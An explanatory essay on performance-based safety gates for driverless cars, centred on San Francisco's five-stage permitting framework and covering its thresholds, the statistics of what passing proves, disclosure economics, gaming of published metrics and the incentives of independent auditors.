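# Publishing and independently auditing the safety metrics that decide when automated systems advance

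## What a safety gate measures, and what disclosure and audit mean

A safety gate is a decision point at which an automated system must meet stated conditions before its developer may use it more widely or with less supervision. The period of restricted use between two gates is called a phase. Companies often introduce driverless cars this way. They test with a safety driver behind the wheel, then remove the driver under tight limits, and later sell rides across a city. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have adopted a related idea. Their safety frameworks are published policies that name the capability levels at which the developer will require stronger safeguards.

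At each gate, someone uses measurements to decide whether the system advances. The quantity measured, such as injuries per million miles, is the gate metric, and the value that separates a pass from a fail is the threshold. The denominator of a rate is the exposure, the amount of use over which events are counted, which for cars is usually miles driven. A company with one collision in 300,000 miles has the same rate as a company with 300 collisions in 90 million miles, so an outsider who sees only the rate cannot tell them apart.

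Licensing has long used such gates for people. In Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road*, Jason Levine, head of the Center for Auto Safety, a US consumer group, pointed out that drivers, pilots and ship operators already go through a trial period and a final exam. In 2019 he proposed the same for autonomous vehicles (AVs). A panel of third-party experts, funded by licensing fees, would judge a developer's simulations and test scenarios against objective criteria before allowing road tests.

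### San Francisco's five stages

San Francisco has since drawn up such a scheme with specific numbers, although it has no power to impose one. Two state agencies, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decide who may run driverless cars on the city's streets. In December 2023, two months after a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian in the city, the board of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which plans and funds transport projects, told its staff to develop a permitting scheme based on performance. Missy Cummings of George Mason University and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University advised them. The board approved the result by nine votes to none on 30 September 2025 (SFCTA, *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework*, 2025). Drew Cooper,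 who presented it to the agency's Community Advisory Committee, called it an advocacy tool for state rulemaking (SFCTA, *Draft Minutes*, 2025). The DMV approved updated rules on 28 April 2026 (Zhou, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, 2026).

SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) has five stages, each with limits on where, when and at what scale a company may operate.

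| | Testing with driver | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per 250,000 residents | 100 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Hours | 24/7 | evening | evening | midday and evening | 24/7 |
| Area | few or no limits | mainly low-density residential | mainly low-density residential | all but the urban core | few or no limits |
| Top speed (mph) | 65 | 25 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
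| Freeways | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Weather | all | fair, up to minor rain or fog | fair, up to minor rain or fog | fair, up to minor rain or fog | all |
| Public passengers | no | yes, without fares | yes, with fares | yes, with fares | yes, with fares |

For a city of San Francisco's size, the fleet limits are about 170 vehicles in the pilot, 340 in the first commercial stage and 1,700 in the second. The pilot has the tightest limits. While a trained person sits ready to take over, the cars may drive nearly anywhere at any hour. Once that person leaves, the permitted fleet halves and the cars may drive only on slow residential streets in the evening, when fewer people are about and a crash is likely to do less harm. *Safety First, Always*, from the advocacy group Families for Safe Streets, also proposes a five-stage pathway, but it starts with simulation, before any car reaches the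 road.

### The metrics and their thresholds

Permission to move up depends on a second table. All its figures except the minimum mileage are events per 100 million miles.

| | Testing with driver | Driverless pilot | Commercial 1 | Commercial 2 | Commercial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum miles to enter | none | 2 million with safety driver | 1 million driverless | 2 million driverless | 5 million driverless |
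| Property-damage-only collisions | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| Injuries | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Fatalities | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| First-responder obstructions | 0 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |
| Disengagements | no limit | 500,000 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Unplanned stops over 2 minutes | n/a | 500,000 | 167,000 | 25,000 | 12,500 |
| Unplanned stops over 15 minutes | n/a | 50,000 | 17,000 | 2,500 | 1,300 |
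| Vehicle retrievals | n/a | 7,000 | 3,000 | 400 | 200 |

According to SFCTA's staff slides, *Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Permitting Framework* (2025), each column gives the values for entering a stage and for staying in it. A company that wants to leave testing must therefore meet the figures in the pilot column. A disengagement, which counts only at that gate, occurs when a test vehicle's automated driving stops or the safety driver takes over. An unplanned stop occurs when a car stands in a travel lane while traffic needs to flow. A retrieval occurs when a person has to come and drive the car away or tow it.

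Collisions, injuries and deaths are lagging metrics because they count harm that has already happened. The rest are leading metrics, which count events that may hurt nobody but can give early warning of worse performance. The lagging thresholds stay at the 2022 national averages for human drivers throughout the table, because the staff hold that worse-than-human safety is never acceptable. The leading thresholds tighten steeply between the pilot and the last stage, by a factor of 40 for two-minute stops.

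The staff's notes on the table explain the steepness by describing the limit on retrievals as roughly one event a week in every stage. That works out to a rate of 7,000 per 100 million miles for a fleet that covers about 2,000 miles a day, and 200 for a fleet that covers about 70,000. Because the permitted number of blocked lanes and tow trucks stays about the same as the fleet grows, the limits reflect how much disruption a city will tolerate as well as how competently the cars drive.

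Small differences in definition matter. In the final text, 1.33 is the national fatality rate excluding alcohol-impaired drivers, but in the slides it is simply the 2022 fatality rate. If the figure includes alcohol-impaired drivers, a fleet could match it and still do worse than sober drivers. Similarly, the definition of obstructing first responders covers any incident they report, but in the reporting template the company marks the obstructions among its own unplanned stops. A fire department and a robotaxi company may well count these differently.

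### Advancing, provisional status and demotion

To test the scheme, the staff invented a company called Omicron and simulated its miles and events from 2022 to 2032. Omicron drove 2.6 million miles with safety drivers and had 1,501 disengagements, or about 57,000 per 100 million miles against a limit of 500,000, so it moved into the pilot. In its first 309,000 driverless miles there, it had one collision that damaged property and hurt nobody. One event over so few miles is a rate of 324 per 100 million, above the threshold of 132, so Omicron went onto provisional status and had to report a falling rate every quarter until it was back under the threshold. Its rate fell below the threshold in May 2024. By October it had driven 1.3 million driverless miles, still with only that one collision, and it advanced with a rate of 77.

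Omicron finished the first commercial stage in one quarter, but the second took more than two years. A cluster of collisions pushed its property-damage and injury rates over their limits during 2025. After both rates had come down, Omicron still could not advance because its rate of two-minute stops, a leading metric, was above the 12,500 that the last stage allows. With fewer such stops, it could have advanced in October 2025 instead of April 2027.

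A regulator can respond to a company's figures in three main ways. It can let the company advance, put it on provisional status, or demote it to a more restrictive stage. It can also revoke the permit. A missed threshold does not automatically trigger any of these responses. If investigators find the other party at fault in a crash with minor damage, the regulator may do nothing, but if the company was negligent, the regulator may restrict or revoke its licence. The staff want the regulator to justify and document its decision in either case, and SFCTA presents provisional status and demotion as alternatives to automatic suspension.

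The simulation shows that the procedure runs from start to finish. It is weak evidence that the thresholds would separate safe companies from unsafe ones, because the staff chose the event rates behind Omicron's record. It also did not test demotion, since Omicron was never demoted.

The rates are cumulative, counting all events and all miles to date, and this design choice deserves more attention than it got. When Omicron entered the second commercial stage with about 2 million driverless miles and one injury, a second injury would have put it over the limit. At the end of the simulation it had 220 million miles and 140 injuries, and it could have added 25 more injuries and stayed below 75 per 100 million miles. A company with a long record can therefore have more new injuries before it reaches the limit, even though much of that record may come from software that its cars no longer run.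 *Public comment on SFCTA CAC item 9* (Hall, 2025) argues that permitting would have to be continuous, because developers can change code and models several times a day and a change to a single constant can have outsized effects. At the committee's meeting, Cooper was asked about software management and answered that the staff had looked at real-world outcomes and had not considered it.

The staff call the collision, injury and fatality thresholds placeholders, and say that a working scheme would need local rates and fuller counts of human crashes, many of which go unreported. They also suggest that alert and attentive drivers might be a better benchmark than the average driver. Their aim is risk management, which limits the public's exposure to danger while the cars operate. Proving safety with statistical rigour is a separate task, and the 5 million miles for the last gate are few for that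 purpose, given a death rate of 1.33 per 100 million miles.

The report used invented data because there was too little real data. Mileage and crash reports were incomplete and fragmented, and before 2025 no California regulator collected data on incidents short of a crash, apart from disengagements. A committee member asked whether Waymo, then the only company with a licence to sell driverless rides in the city, had met the criteria when it expanded citywide, and whether it met them now. Cooper replied that city staff did not know, and that this was one of the reasons for the report.

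### What can be disclosed, and to whom

The answer to that committee member depends on several pieces of information, and a company or regulator can release some while withholding others. The definition of the metric comes first, because "unplanned stop" means little unless readers know whether a stop counts after two minutes or fifteen. The threshold lets outsiders see how strict the gate is and notice if someone changes it. Raw counts with their exposure let anyone recompute the rate or try a different threshold. The pass or fail result is the easiest to publish, but readers have to take it on trust if it is published alone. The reasons for the decision matter most when a regulator lets a company continue above a threshold or holds it back below one.

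Each of these can be kept inside the company or disclosed to the regulator, an auditor, or the public. For example, a company might publish its definitions, file its counts in confidence, and open the underlying vehicle records only to an auditor. The San Francisco proposal comes close to full public disclosure. Its templates would make public every vehicle's monthly mileage, split by who or what was driving, and the time, place and duration of every unplanned stop, with limited exceptions for personal information. The proposal is less definite about reasons. The staff ask the regulator to document its decisions and to publish companies' performance, but do not say that the documented reasons should be public.

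People often run together four arrangements that differ in who controls the information.

An internal performance log consists of records a developer keeps for its own use and under its own control. It can be far more detailed than anything a regulator asks for, and the developer can change what counts as an event at any time.

A regulatory filing gives an agency specified data, often in a fixed format, and the data may never be made public. Companies can ask the agency to withhold confidential business information, meaning material whose disclosure would harm them commercially. SFCTA found that the first reports under the CPUC's 2025 reporting requirements were heavily redacted, and noted that the commission's website listed some confidentiality claims from more than three years earlier as "under review".

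Public disclosure makes metrics, thresholds or results available to anyone. According to SFCTA (2026), the AV Safety Data Act, a bill before the US Congress in early 2026, would require companies to publish their driverless miles and incidents such as unplanned stops and blocking emergency vehicles. With such data, outsiders can check a company's arithmetic but not whether it counted every event.

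In an independent audit, a party the developer does not control checks the developer's evidence and claims against stated criteria. An auditor can examine records that the public never sees, which makes an audit possible where disclosure is not, but the public then depends on the auditor's competence, access and candour. San Francisco's framework does not include an auditor. The regulator would work from reports that companies compile themselves, and most of the checking would have to happen through publication. The expert panel in Levine's proposal is closer to an audit.

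Auditors may also have to assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The evidence can include injury rates, simulation results, engineering analyses and descriptions of how the company handles faults. LaForte (2026), in *Appropriate $75,000 in Prop L Funds, with Conditions, for Federal Autonomous Vehicle*, told the San Francisco board that Congress was considering the SELF DRIVE Act, which would bring safety cases written by manufacturers into federal law, along with a national repository of crash data and wider federal power to override state and local rules. Auditing a safety case requires judging whether the argument holds, whereas checking a rate is largely counting.

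### What the evidence has to settle

One statistical question is how many miles a company needs to drive before its rate is good evidence of its safety. Another is what happens to a metric once everyone knows the pass mark. To reduce two-minute stops, a company might improve its driving, or it might have a remote operator move each stalled car forward after one minute and fifty seconds.

Other questions concern practice. Regulators' and developers' documents can show which metrics and thresholds are public now and what an outside checker may see. Experiments may show whether auditors report more honestly when the company they audit does not choose or pay them, and whether people trust a system more, or more accurately, after disclosure. We can also check past cases to see whether researchers using published crash data have learned anything that the developers had not already said, and whether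 investigators with access to internal records have found the developer's own account wrong.

For frontier AI there is a further difficulty, which is that nobody has agreed on the equivalent of a mile.

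## What theory and statistics say about publishing and auditing gate metrics

A company that runs driverless cars knows how often they crash, which crashes it counted and which streets it avoided. The regulator at a safety gate knows much less. This imbalance can lead to what economists call adverse selection. When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they treat them all as average, so makers of good products gain little from their quality and makers of bad ones profit from the confusion. Similarly, a regulator who cannot tell a safe fleet from a dangerous one has to hold both back or let both through.

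### Why a company's silence is hard to read

Suppose three robotaxi companies have injury rates of 30, 60 and 120 per 100 million miles, and a regulator knows the rates but not which company has which. It will assume the average, 70, for each. The safest company therefore gains by publishing its rate. The other two now average 90, so the company at 60 gains by publishing too, and the regulator can infer that the third company's rate is 120. Economists call this process unravelling. If it always ran to completion, laws requiring publication would be unnecessary.

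In practice, companies often don't disclose their quality voluntarily. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the economics of disclosure and lists eight assumptions behind the prediction that they will, including that the audience draws the right inference from silence. Restaurants have usually not published their hygiene reports until a law required it, and hospital patients may go on believing that their own hospital is above average even if it publishes no score. Whole industries may also stay silent. Cigarette makers all avoided discussing long-term harm, even those whose cigarettes were less harmful, because doing so would have lowered demand for all of them. A robotaxi company with a good record might avoid discussing crashes for the same reason.

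A company with no injuries so far might also worry about publishing its early record, because that record can only get worse and the company will face questions if it later stops publishing. SFCTA notes that Waymo stopped disclosing its San Francisco trip numbers in 2025.

A company may also publish nothing because it never measured the harm it causes. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products cause. A firm that learns the answer publishes it only if it is better than what consumers assume about firms that publish nothing. Consumers cannot tell whether a silent firm buried a bad result or never ran the study, so silence lowers their opinion of the firm, but not to the worst case. In the example above, a regulator might think the last company is equally likely to be hiding a rate of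 120 or to have never measured its rate. If the regulator's best guess for an unmeasured rate is 70, it would assume 95, and a company with a rate of 120 would do better to stay quiet. This advantage of staying quiet is the main economic argument for compulsory disclosure.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

Publishing a threshold before the results also makes it harder to change. A fleet with four injuries in 5 million miles has a rate of 80 per 100 million, which fails San Francisco's threshold of 75. A regulator under pressure, or a developer running its own gate, could raise the threshold to 85 or decide that one of the four injuries was too minor to count. Only insiders would know about the change unless the threshold and the definition of an injury were already public, in which case whoever made it would have to explain why.

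Companies benefit as well. Dranove and Jin cite theoretical work in which a certifier's ratings become more informative if it commits to its criteria before sellers decide how much to invest in quality. SFCTA's staff similarly cite conveying expectations to industry and promoting consistent decisions as reasons for publishing their performance standards. Discretion over enforcement weakens this commitment unless the regulator publishes its reasons along with the numbers.

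### What the San Francisco thresholds can tell apart

A published threshold is useful only if passing it is evidence of safety. The simplest way to check this is with the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If a fleet's injury rate and mileage imply *m* injuries on average, the chance of exactly *k* injuries is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, and the chance of none is e^(−m).

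San Francisco's threshold is 75 injuries per 100 million miles, the average for human drivers in 2022. One injury in a million miles is already a rate of 100 per 100 million, so a company passes the million-mile gate only if it has had none. A fleet exactly as safe as the human average has 0.75 injuries per million miles on average, so its chance of passing is e^(−0.75), or 47%. A fleet twice as dangerous has a chance of e^(−1.5), or 22%.

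At 5 million miles, the average fleet would be expected to have 3.75 injuries. Three injuries give a rate of 60 and four give 80, so the rule allows at most three. The pass rates in the last column are the probabilities of three or fewer injuries. The column for 2 million miles was calculated the same way.

| Fleet's true injury rate | Chance of passing at 1 million miles (0 injuries allowed) | At 2 million (1 allowed) | At 5 million (3 allowed) |
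|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human average | 69% | 83% | 88% |
| Human average | 47% | 56% | 48% |
| Twice the human average | 22% | 20% | 6% |

The 5-million-mile gate separates the safest fleets from the most dangerous fairly well, but the million-mile gate lets through more than a fifth of fleets that are twice as dangerous as human drivers and stops almost a third of those that are twice as safe. Real injury counts would be noisier, because one crash can injure several people.

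California's DMV sets a much lower minimum of 50,000 test miles. The expected number of injuries over that distance is 0.04 for an average fleet. Such a fleet would have no injuries 96% of the time, and one twice as dangerous would have none 93% of the time, so an injury-free record is almost no evidence either way. But 50,000 miles are enough to measure common events. A company at San Francisco's limit for disengagements would have about 250 of them. Early gates therefore have to rely on leading metrics, which are also the easiest to manipulate.

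The result also depends on when the regulator assesses the company. A company with one injury at a million miles fails, but if it drives on without another, its cumulative rate falls to 75 per 100 million miles at 1.33 million miles. If it may advance at that point, the average fleet's chance of passing rises from 47% to 75%, and the chance for a fleet twice as dangerous rises from 22% to 43%. Omicron, SFCTA's simulated company, left the pilot this way after an early collision, because the property-damage rate from a single collision falls to the limit at about 758,000 miles. Its collision was not unusual, since about a third of average fleets would have had at least one in their first 309,000 miles. To interpret a pass, an outsider therefore needs the dates of all the regulator's assessments, including those the company failed.

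### Deaths are too rare to count

Fatality rates are much harder to establish. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive far enough without a death that a fleet with a rate of exactly 1.33 would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. Solving e^(−m) = 0.05, where *m* is the expected number of deaths at that rate, gives about 3.0, and dividing by 1.33 per 100 million miles gives about 225 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used the 2013 rate of 1.09 and got 275 million with nearly the same calculation. They noted that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even Omicron, with 220 million simulated driverless miles and no deaths, falls just short of 225 million.

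At San Francisco's last gate, after 5 million miles, a fleet with ten times the benchmark fatality rate would still have an even chance of having killed nobody. A single death would put a company above the threshold until it had driven 75 million miles. A safe company can therefore fail the fatality line in the table because of one accident, while that line would rarely reveal a dangerous company in time.

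These figures assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if some deaths occur, a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that difference with 95% confidence. For injuries, the figure is 161 million miles.

A strict gate that requires proof of safety keeps out most fleets that are safer than human drivers, along with nearly all that are not. At 5 million miles, a fleet would need to have had no injuries to show with 95% confidence that its injury rate was below 75. The average fleet would pass that test 2% of the time, and a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would pass only 15% of the time. SFCTA's framework avoids this problem because it does not require proof, although the public may well read a pass as proof.

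Yoshida and Koopman, in *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, note that major software changes tend to invalidate the miles a fleet has already driven as evidence. If a company rewrites its software every few months, it may never accumulate 225 million relevant miles.

The other problem is that nobody judges a fleet on miles alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list by a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem with colleagues, argued that no company would build a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. The useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose an assessor thinks a fleet is either half as dangerous as human drivers or twice as dangerous. A million miles without an injury are about three times as likely if the fleet is the safer of the two. An assessor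 who gave that possibility a 50% chance beforehand should now give it about 75%, but one who started at 10% should be at only 25%, and one who started at 90% should be at 96%. The same published record can therefore reasonably convince one reader and leave another doubtful. To settle the difference, they would have to look at the engineering evidence, which a published injury rate does not include.

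### What outsiders can check

If a regulator announces only that a company has passed the 5-million-mile gate, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had no injuries or three.

A published rate is better, but readers also need the mileage to tell how uncertain it is. If two companies each report 60 injuries per 100 million miles, the range of true rates consistent with the data (the 95% confidence interval) is about 12 to 175 for a company that has driven 5 million miles and about 46 to 77 for one that has driven 100 million. The first company could be more than twice as dangerous as human drivers.

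Counts are no use for this purpose without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. In the database of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, SFCTA found 681 reported collisions involving driverless cars in San Francisco between July 2021 and May 2025. NHTSA does not require companies to report their miles, so nobody can calculate a collision rate from that database alone.

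If a company publishes its event counts and exposure but not its threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it met the standard. With all three, they can recompute the decision and see how close it was, but only an auditor can check that the company counted every event.

### The case for secrecy

The best-known serious objection to publishing gate metrics is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

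Dranove and Jin describe evidence that some hospitals responded to published report cards by avoiding the sickest patients. A robotaxi company could similarly avoid more dangerous streets. Suppose its cars injure 50 people per 100 million miles on quiet roads and 150 downtown. If it splits its driving evenly, its rate is 100 and it fails the gate. If it moves three quarters of its miles to quiet roads, its rate falls to 75, though its cars are no safer on either kind of street. Companies may also invest in whatever a regulator publishes and neglect the rest. Volkswagen took tuning to a known test to an extreme, with software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test.

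Bank regulators have argued for years about how much to disclose about their tests. The US Federal Reserve's annual stress tests use models to estimate how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and the Fed long kept many details of those models secret despite complaints from banks. In a 2016 speech quoted in Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), Fed governor Daniel Tarullo said that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system" by taking risks that the models capture badly.

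Leitner and Williams (2023) analyze this tradeoff theoretically in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. If the regulator reveals its model, banks game it, but if the model is secret, banks may avoid socially useful investments for fear of failing the test. The regulator can fix the second problem by making the test easier, but some disclosure may still be best, for example when a shortage of capital would not do much harm. A robotaxi company facing a secret test might similarly refuse to serve steep or foggy streets where people want rides.

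The Fed has since moved towards publishing its models. According to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*, it committed to this in 2024 after business groups sued it, and its board approved the proposals by six votes to one in October 2025. The Federal Reserve (2025) then asked for public comment on the models and on changes to them. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could calculate new ones from models that take the comments into account. The change is too recent to show whether banks will game the published models, and because it followed a lawsuit, it is weak evidence that the Fed had stopped worrying about gaming.

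Published figures can also mislead people who read them in good faith. Two fleets that are exactly as safe as the average human driver have a 50% chance of getting different results at the million-mile gate, and newspapers would then rank one above the other.

The human benchmark also has problems. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about a quarter of injuries in human-driven crashes go unreported. If that is still true, the real human rate is nearer 100 than 75, and a fleet that matched that rate and reported every injury would pass the 5-million-mile gate only 27% of the time. Yoshida and Koopman add that a fair baseline must account for vehicle age, weather and driving conditions.

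Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Competitors would learn little from a threshold and an injury count, but they could use the vehicle-level reports that SFCTA proposes to estimate the size of a fleet, how heavily it is used and where its software performs poorly. Companies have gone to court to keep such material confidential.

The objection that worries me least at first sight and most on reflection is often missing from public debate.

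A company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to investigate less. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms do more research when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory, because they can then use good results and withhold bad ones. Compulsory disclosure gives the public a larger share of what firms know, but firms know less, so either rule can be better overall. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the findings.

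In the model, the trade-off remains if firms pay only for harm caused by negligence, but disappears if they pay for all harm regardless of fault, because customers who expect full compensation do not need to know the risk. This result is less reassuring for driverless cars, because money cannot fully compensate for a death and many of the people at risk are pedestrians who never chose the product.

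### Ways to publish without spoiling the test

Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would no longer discourage firms from measuring if a regulator could control how much they measure. They doubt that regulators know enough to do this well, and cite US rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A safety gate partly controls measurement anyway, because a company that has not driven the minimum miles cannot advance. Injuries are also hard to leave unmeasured because other people notice them. The risk that companies will avoid measuring is greatest for near misses and brief stops that only their own sensors record, so a regulator that wants those figures has to specify what companies must log.

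Companies find it harder to game a safety metric if the regulator publishes the metric and threshold but keeps the test scenarios secret, as an examiner publishes the syllabus but not the questions. A driverless car might have to handle 200 simulated crossings drawn at random from a much larger secret set. Secrecy also matters for frontier AI, because a developer that has the test questions can train a model on the answers. However, companies learn from each attempt, so the regulator has to keep writing new tests, which is expensive.

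The regulator can also publish after the decision. Once a company has passed or failed, releasing the counts, the exposure and even the scenarios can no longer help it at that gate. The next company will see them, so this works better for results than for tests the regulator wants to reuse. If the threshold also has to stay secret, the regulator can deposit a sealed copy with a third party before the decision and open it afterwards to show that nobody changed it.

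The remedy for easy miles is more disclosure. If a company reports its miles by area and time of day, anyone can compare its downtown rate with its rate on quiet streets. Records too sensitive to publish can go only to an auditor, who checks that the public totals are complete and correct.

### Who pays the auditor

Giving only an auditor access to the metrics shifts the incentive problem to the auditor. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports a failure may lose the client, while one who passes a doubtful system keeps the income but risks a scandal later. The auditor gains from leniency when the fees at stake, multiplied by the chance of losing them through honesty, exceed the damage from a scandal, multiplied by the chance of one.

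That last chance is small because serious accidents are rare. If an auditor passes a fleet twice as deadly as the 1.33 benchmark, the fleet still has a 77% chance of killing nobody in its next 10 million miles. If it does kill someone, the auditor can say that a safe fleet might have done the same.

Dranove and Jin explain that companies issuing bonds choose and pay their credit rating agencies, which may lead the agencies to be generous to win future business. Competition between agencies can make this worse, because issuers shop around. Suppose three honest auditors each have an independent 30% chance of mistakenly passing an unsafe system. A company that hires all three and publishes only the best result has a 66% chance of getting a pass. Requiring companies to disclose every audit they commission would remove most of this advantage.

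Reputation is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a certifier can build a good name and then exploit it, and in some markets customers prefer a lenient certifier. Garages that test car emissions may attract business through a reputation for easy passes, and some motor vehicle departments send anonymous testers to catch them. Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire, since people do not discount biased advice enough and the adviser may feel freer to exaggerate.

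Theory also gives reasons to doubt voluntary audits. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximising certifier paid by sellers chooses a design under which only some sellers learn their quality, so bad ones can hide among the uninformed. A regulator who wanted the market to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test that more sellers took. Bertomeu and Marinovic (2011), in *Disclosure of Hard vs. Soft Information*, found that untruthful managers are more likely than truthful ones to have the verifiable parts of their accounts certified. A robotaxi company could, for instance, have its mileage audited but leave its crash classifications unchecked. An audit that the company requests should therefore reassure the public only about what the auditor examined.

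The obvious remedy is for someone other than the audited company to choose and pay the auditor. Levine proposes doing this through a panel funded by licensing fees. A regulator could also collect a levy and assign auditors at random, which economists have tried in the field. Either arrangement removes the auditor's fear of losing a client, but other sources of bias can remain. Dranove and Jin note that financial analysts can slant their reports to protect their careers. Somebody also still has to check the auditors. If the regulator publishes each fleet's injury counts and miles after the gate, anyone can compare the later records of fleets passed by different auditors, although at these injury rates the comparison would need many millions of miles.

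## How an audit between phases differs from a developer's own log

Some developers have described how they decide that a new version of their software is ready for the road. Anyone designing an audit can start from these accounts, because an auditor would have to check the same decisions.

### How developers decide

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at Waymo (2025), sets out twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release. Some resemble San Francisco's gate metrics. Staff compare predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, with a benchmark for human drivers, and they have target rates for improper stops. Others concern the work behind the system, such as whether engineers have finished their safety analyses and closed serious issues on time.

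At Waymo, each evaluation method has an owner, who recommends targets and later writes a report on how the release performed. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to approve the release. Waymo fixes or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation cycle, which is good practice, but the same board approves both the targets and the release.

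Besides approving or rejecting a release, the board can limit it to certain weather, introduce it gradually across the fleet, cap its total mileage and divide that mileage between cities. Waymo's own gates are therefore much finer than San Francisco's five stages.

Favarò and colleagues publish the criteria without the values. For example, the criterion for severe crashes gives the frequency at which staff prioritise a group of scenarios as "X%". They argue that industry and regulators must agree on which metrics to use before agreeing on minimum benchmarks. They also say that no criterion dominates the others, and that Waymo combines the twelve by judgement because nobody can yet add up such different risks into a single number. An outsider with all twelve targets and results therefore still could not recompute the decision.

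In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe how BMW approached the release of its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the person behind the wheel looks away. They reject proving safety through road miles alone, for the reason Kalra and Paddock gave. Instead, they break the system into parts, measure how often each part fails, and use those rates to calculate how often the whole system will fail.

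They illustrate this with a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Each sensor's estimated failure probability is its misses plus one, divided by the encounters plus two, which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake only if at least two sensors miss at once. If their failures are independent, the chance of this is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole car, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

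The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that heavy rain blinds two sensors together in one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about ten times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case. Werling and colleagues include a separate analysis of dependent failures in their full framework. To check it, an outsider would need to know which sensors failed in each encounter, and a table of failure rates would not be enough. BMW's paper cannot supply this information because, as it states, its examples give up some realism, particularly in the numbers, to make the method easier to follow.

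Rules at other companies appear to be no more uniform. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries, none of them based in the United States. They found no single universal criterion for moving forward. One practitioner judged results against requirements written before the tests began. Another described releases in stages, each with a mileage target. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said time and resources affected how much testing they did.

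This evidence is modest because the researchers recruited seven of the nine through people they already knew and did not inspect any company's records. But Werling and colleagues also say that existing standards alone are not enough to validate a system like BMW's. An auditor at a safety gate therefore has no accepted pass mark and has to use the developer's criteria or some that a regulator has chosen.

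### Log and audit compared

The table compares a developer's internal performance log with an independent audit that works as it should. Real audits often fall short, usually because the developer limits what the auditor may see.

| | Internal performance log | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines an event? | The developer, who can change the definition | Whoever wrote the audit criteria |
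| Who chooses the sample? | Engineers looking for faults to fix | The auditor, preferably at random |
| Is the exposure complete? | Only the developer knows | The auditor compares the log with other records |
| Did the criteria come before the results? | Only insiders can tell | The auditor checks dated documents |
| Can anyone recompute the result? | The developer's staff | The auditor, given raw data and tools |
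| Which software does it describe? | Every version, as it runs | The version in use at the time of the audit |
| Who may publish? | The developer | Depends on the contract or the law |
| What follows a bad finding? | The developer fixes, restricts or accepts the problem | A regulator can hold back the next phase |

The same records can produce different results under different definitions. Waymo distinguishes a stop, from which a car can recover, from a stranding, which ends with someone retrieving the car. A car that blocks a lane for twenty minutes and then drives on has only stopped. One measure suggested by Favarò and colleagues, the duration of stops relative to exposure, counts one twenty-minute stop the same as twenty one-minute stops. Under San Francisco's framework, the long stop would count against both the two-minute and fifteen-minute limits, and the twenty short ones would count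 against neither. Each definition is useful, but an auditor has to know which one produced the figure.

The choice of sample matters most for events that need judgement. Suppose a company has marked 10,000 near misses as harmless, and 2% of them were serious. An auditor who reviews 150 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the serious ones. If the company picks the 150, finding no serious ones is very weak evidence that the rest were harmless.

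An auditor cannot find unlogged events by sampling the log, and has to start from records that someone else made, such as police reports, insurance claims or towing invoices. For example, a fleet might have driven 100 million miles and logged 180 retrievals, below San Francisco's final limit of 200. Suppose the auditor collects 40 towing invoices and finds only 32 of those retrievals in the log. If the log misses other retrievals at the same rate, the true total is about 225 and the fleet fails. That estimate would be too low if retrievals where an employee drives the car away were more likely to go unrecorded than towed ones.

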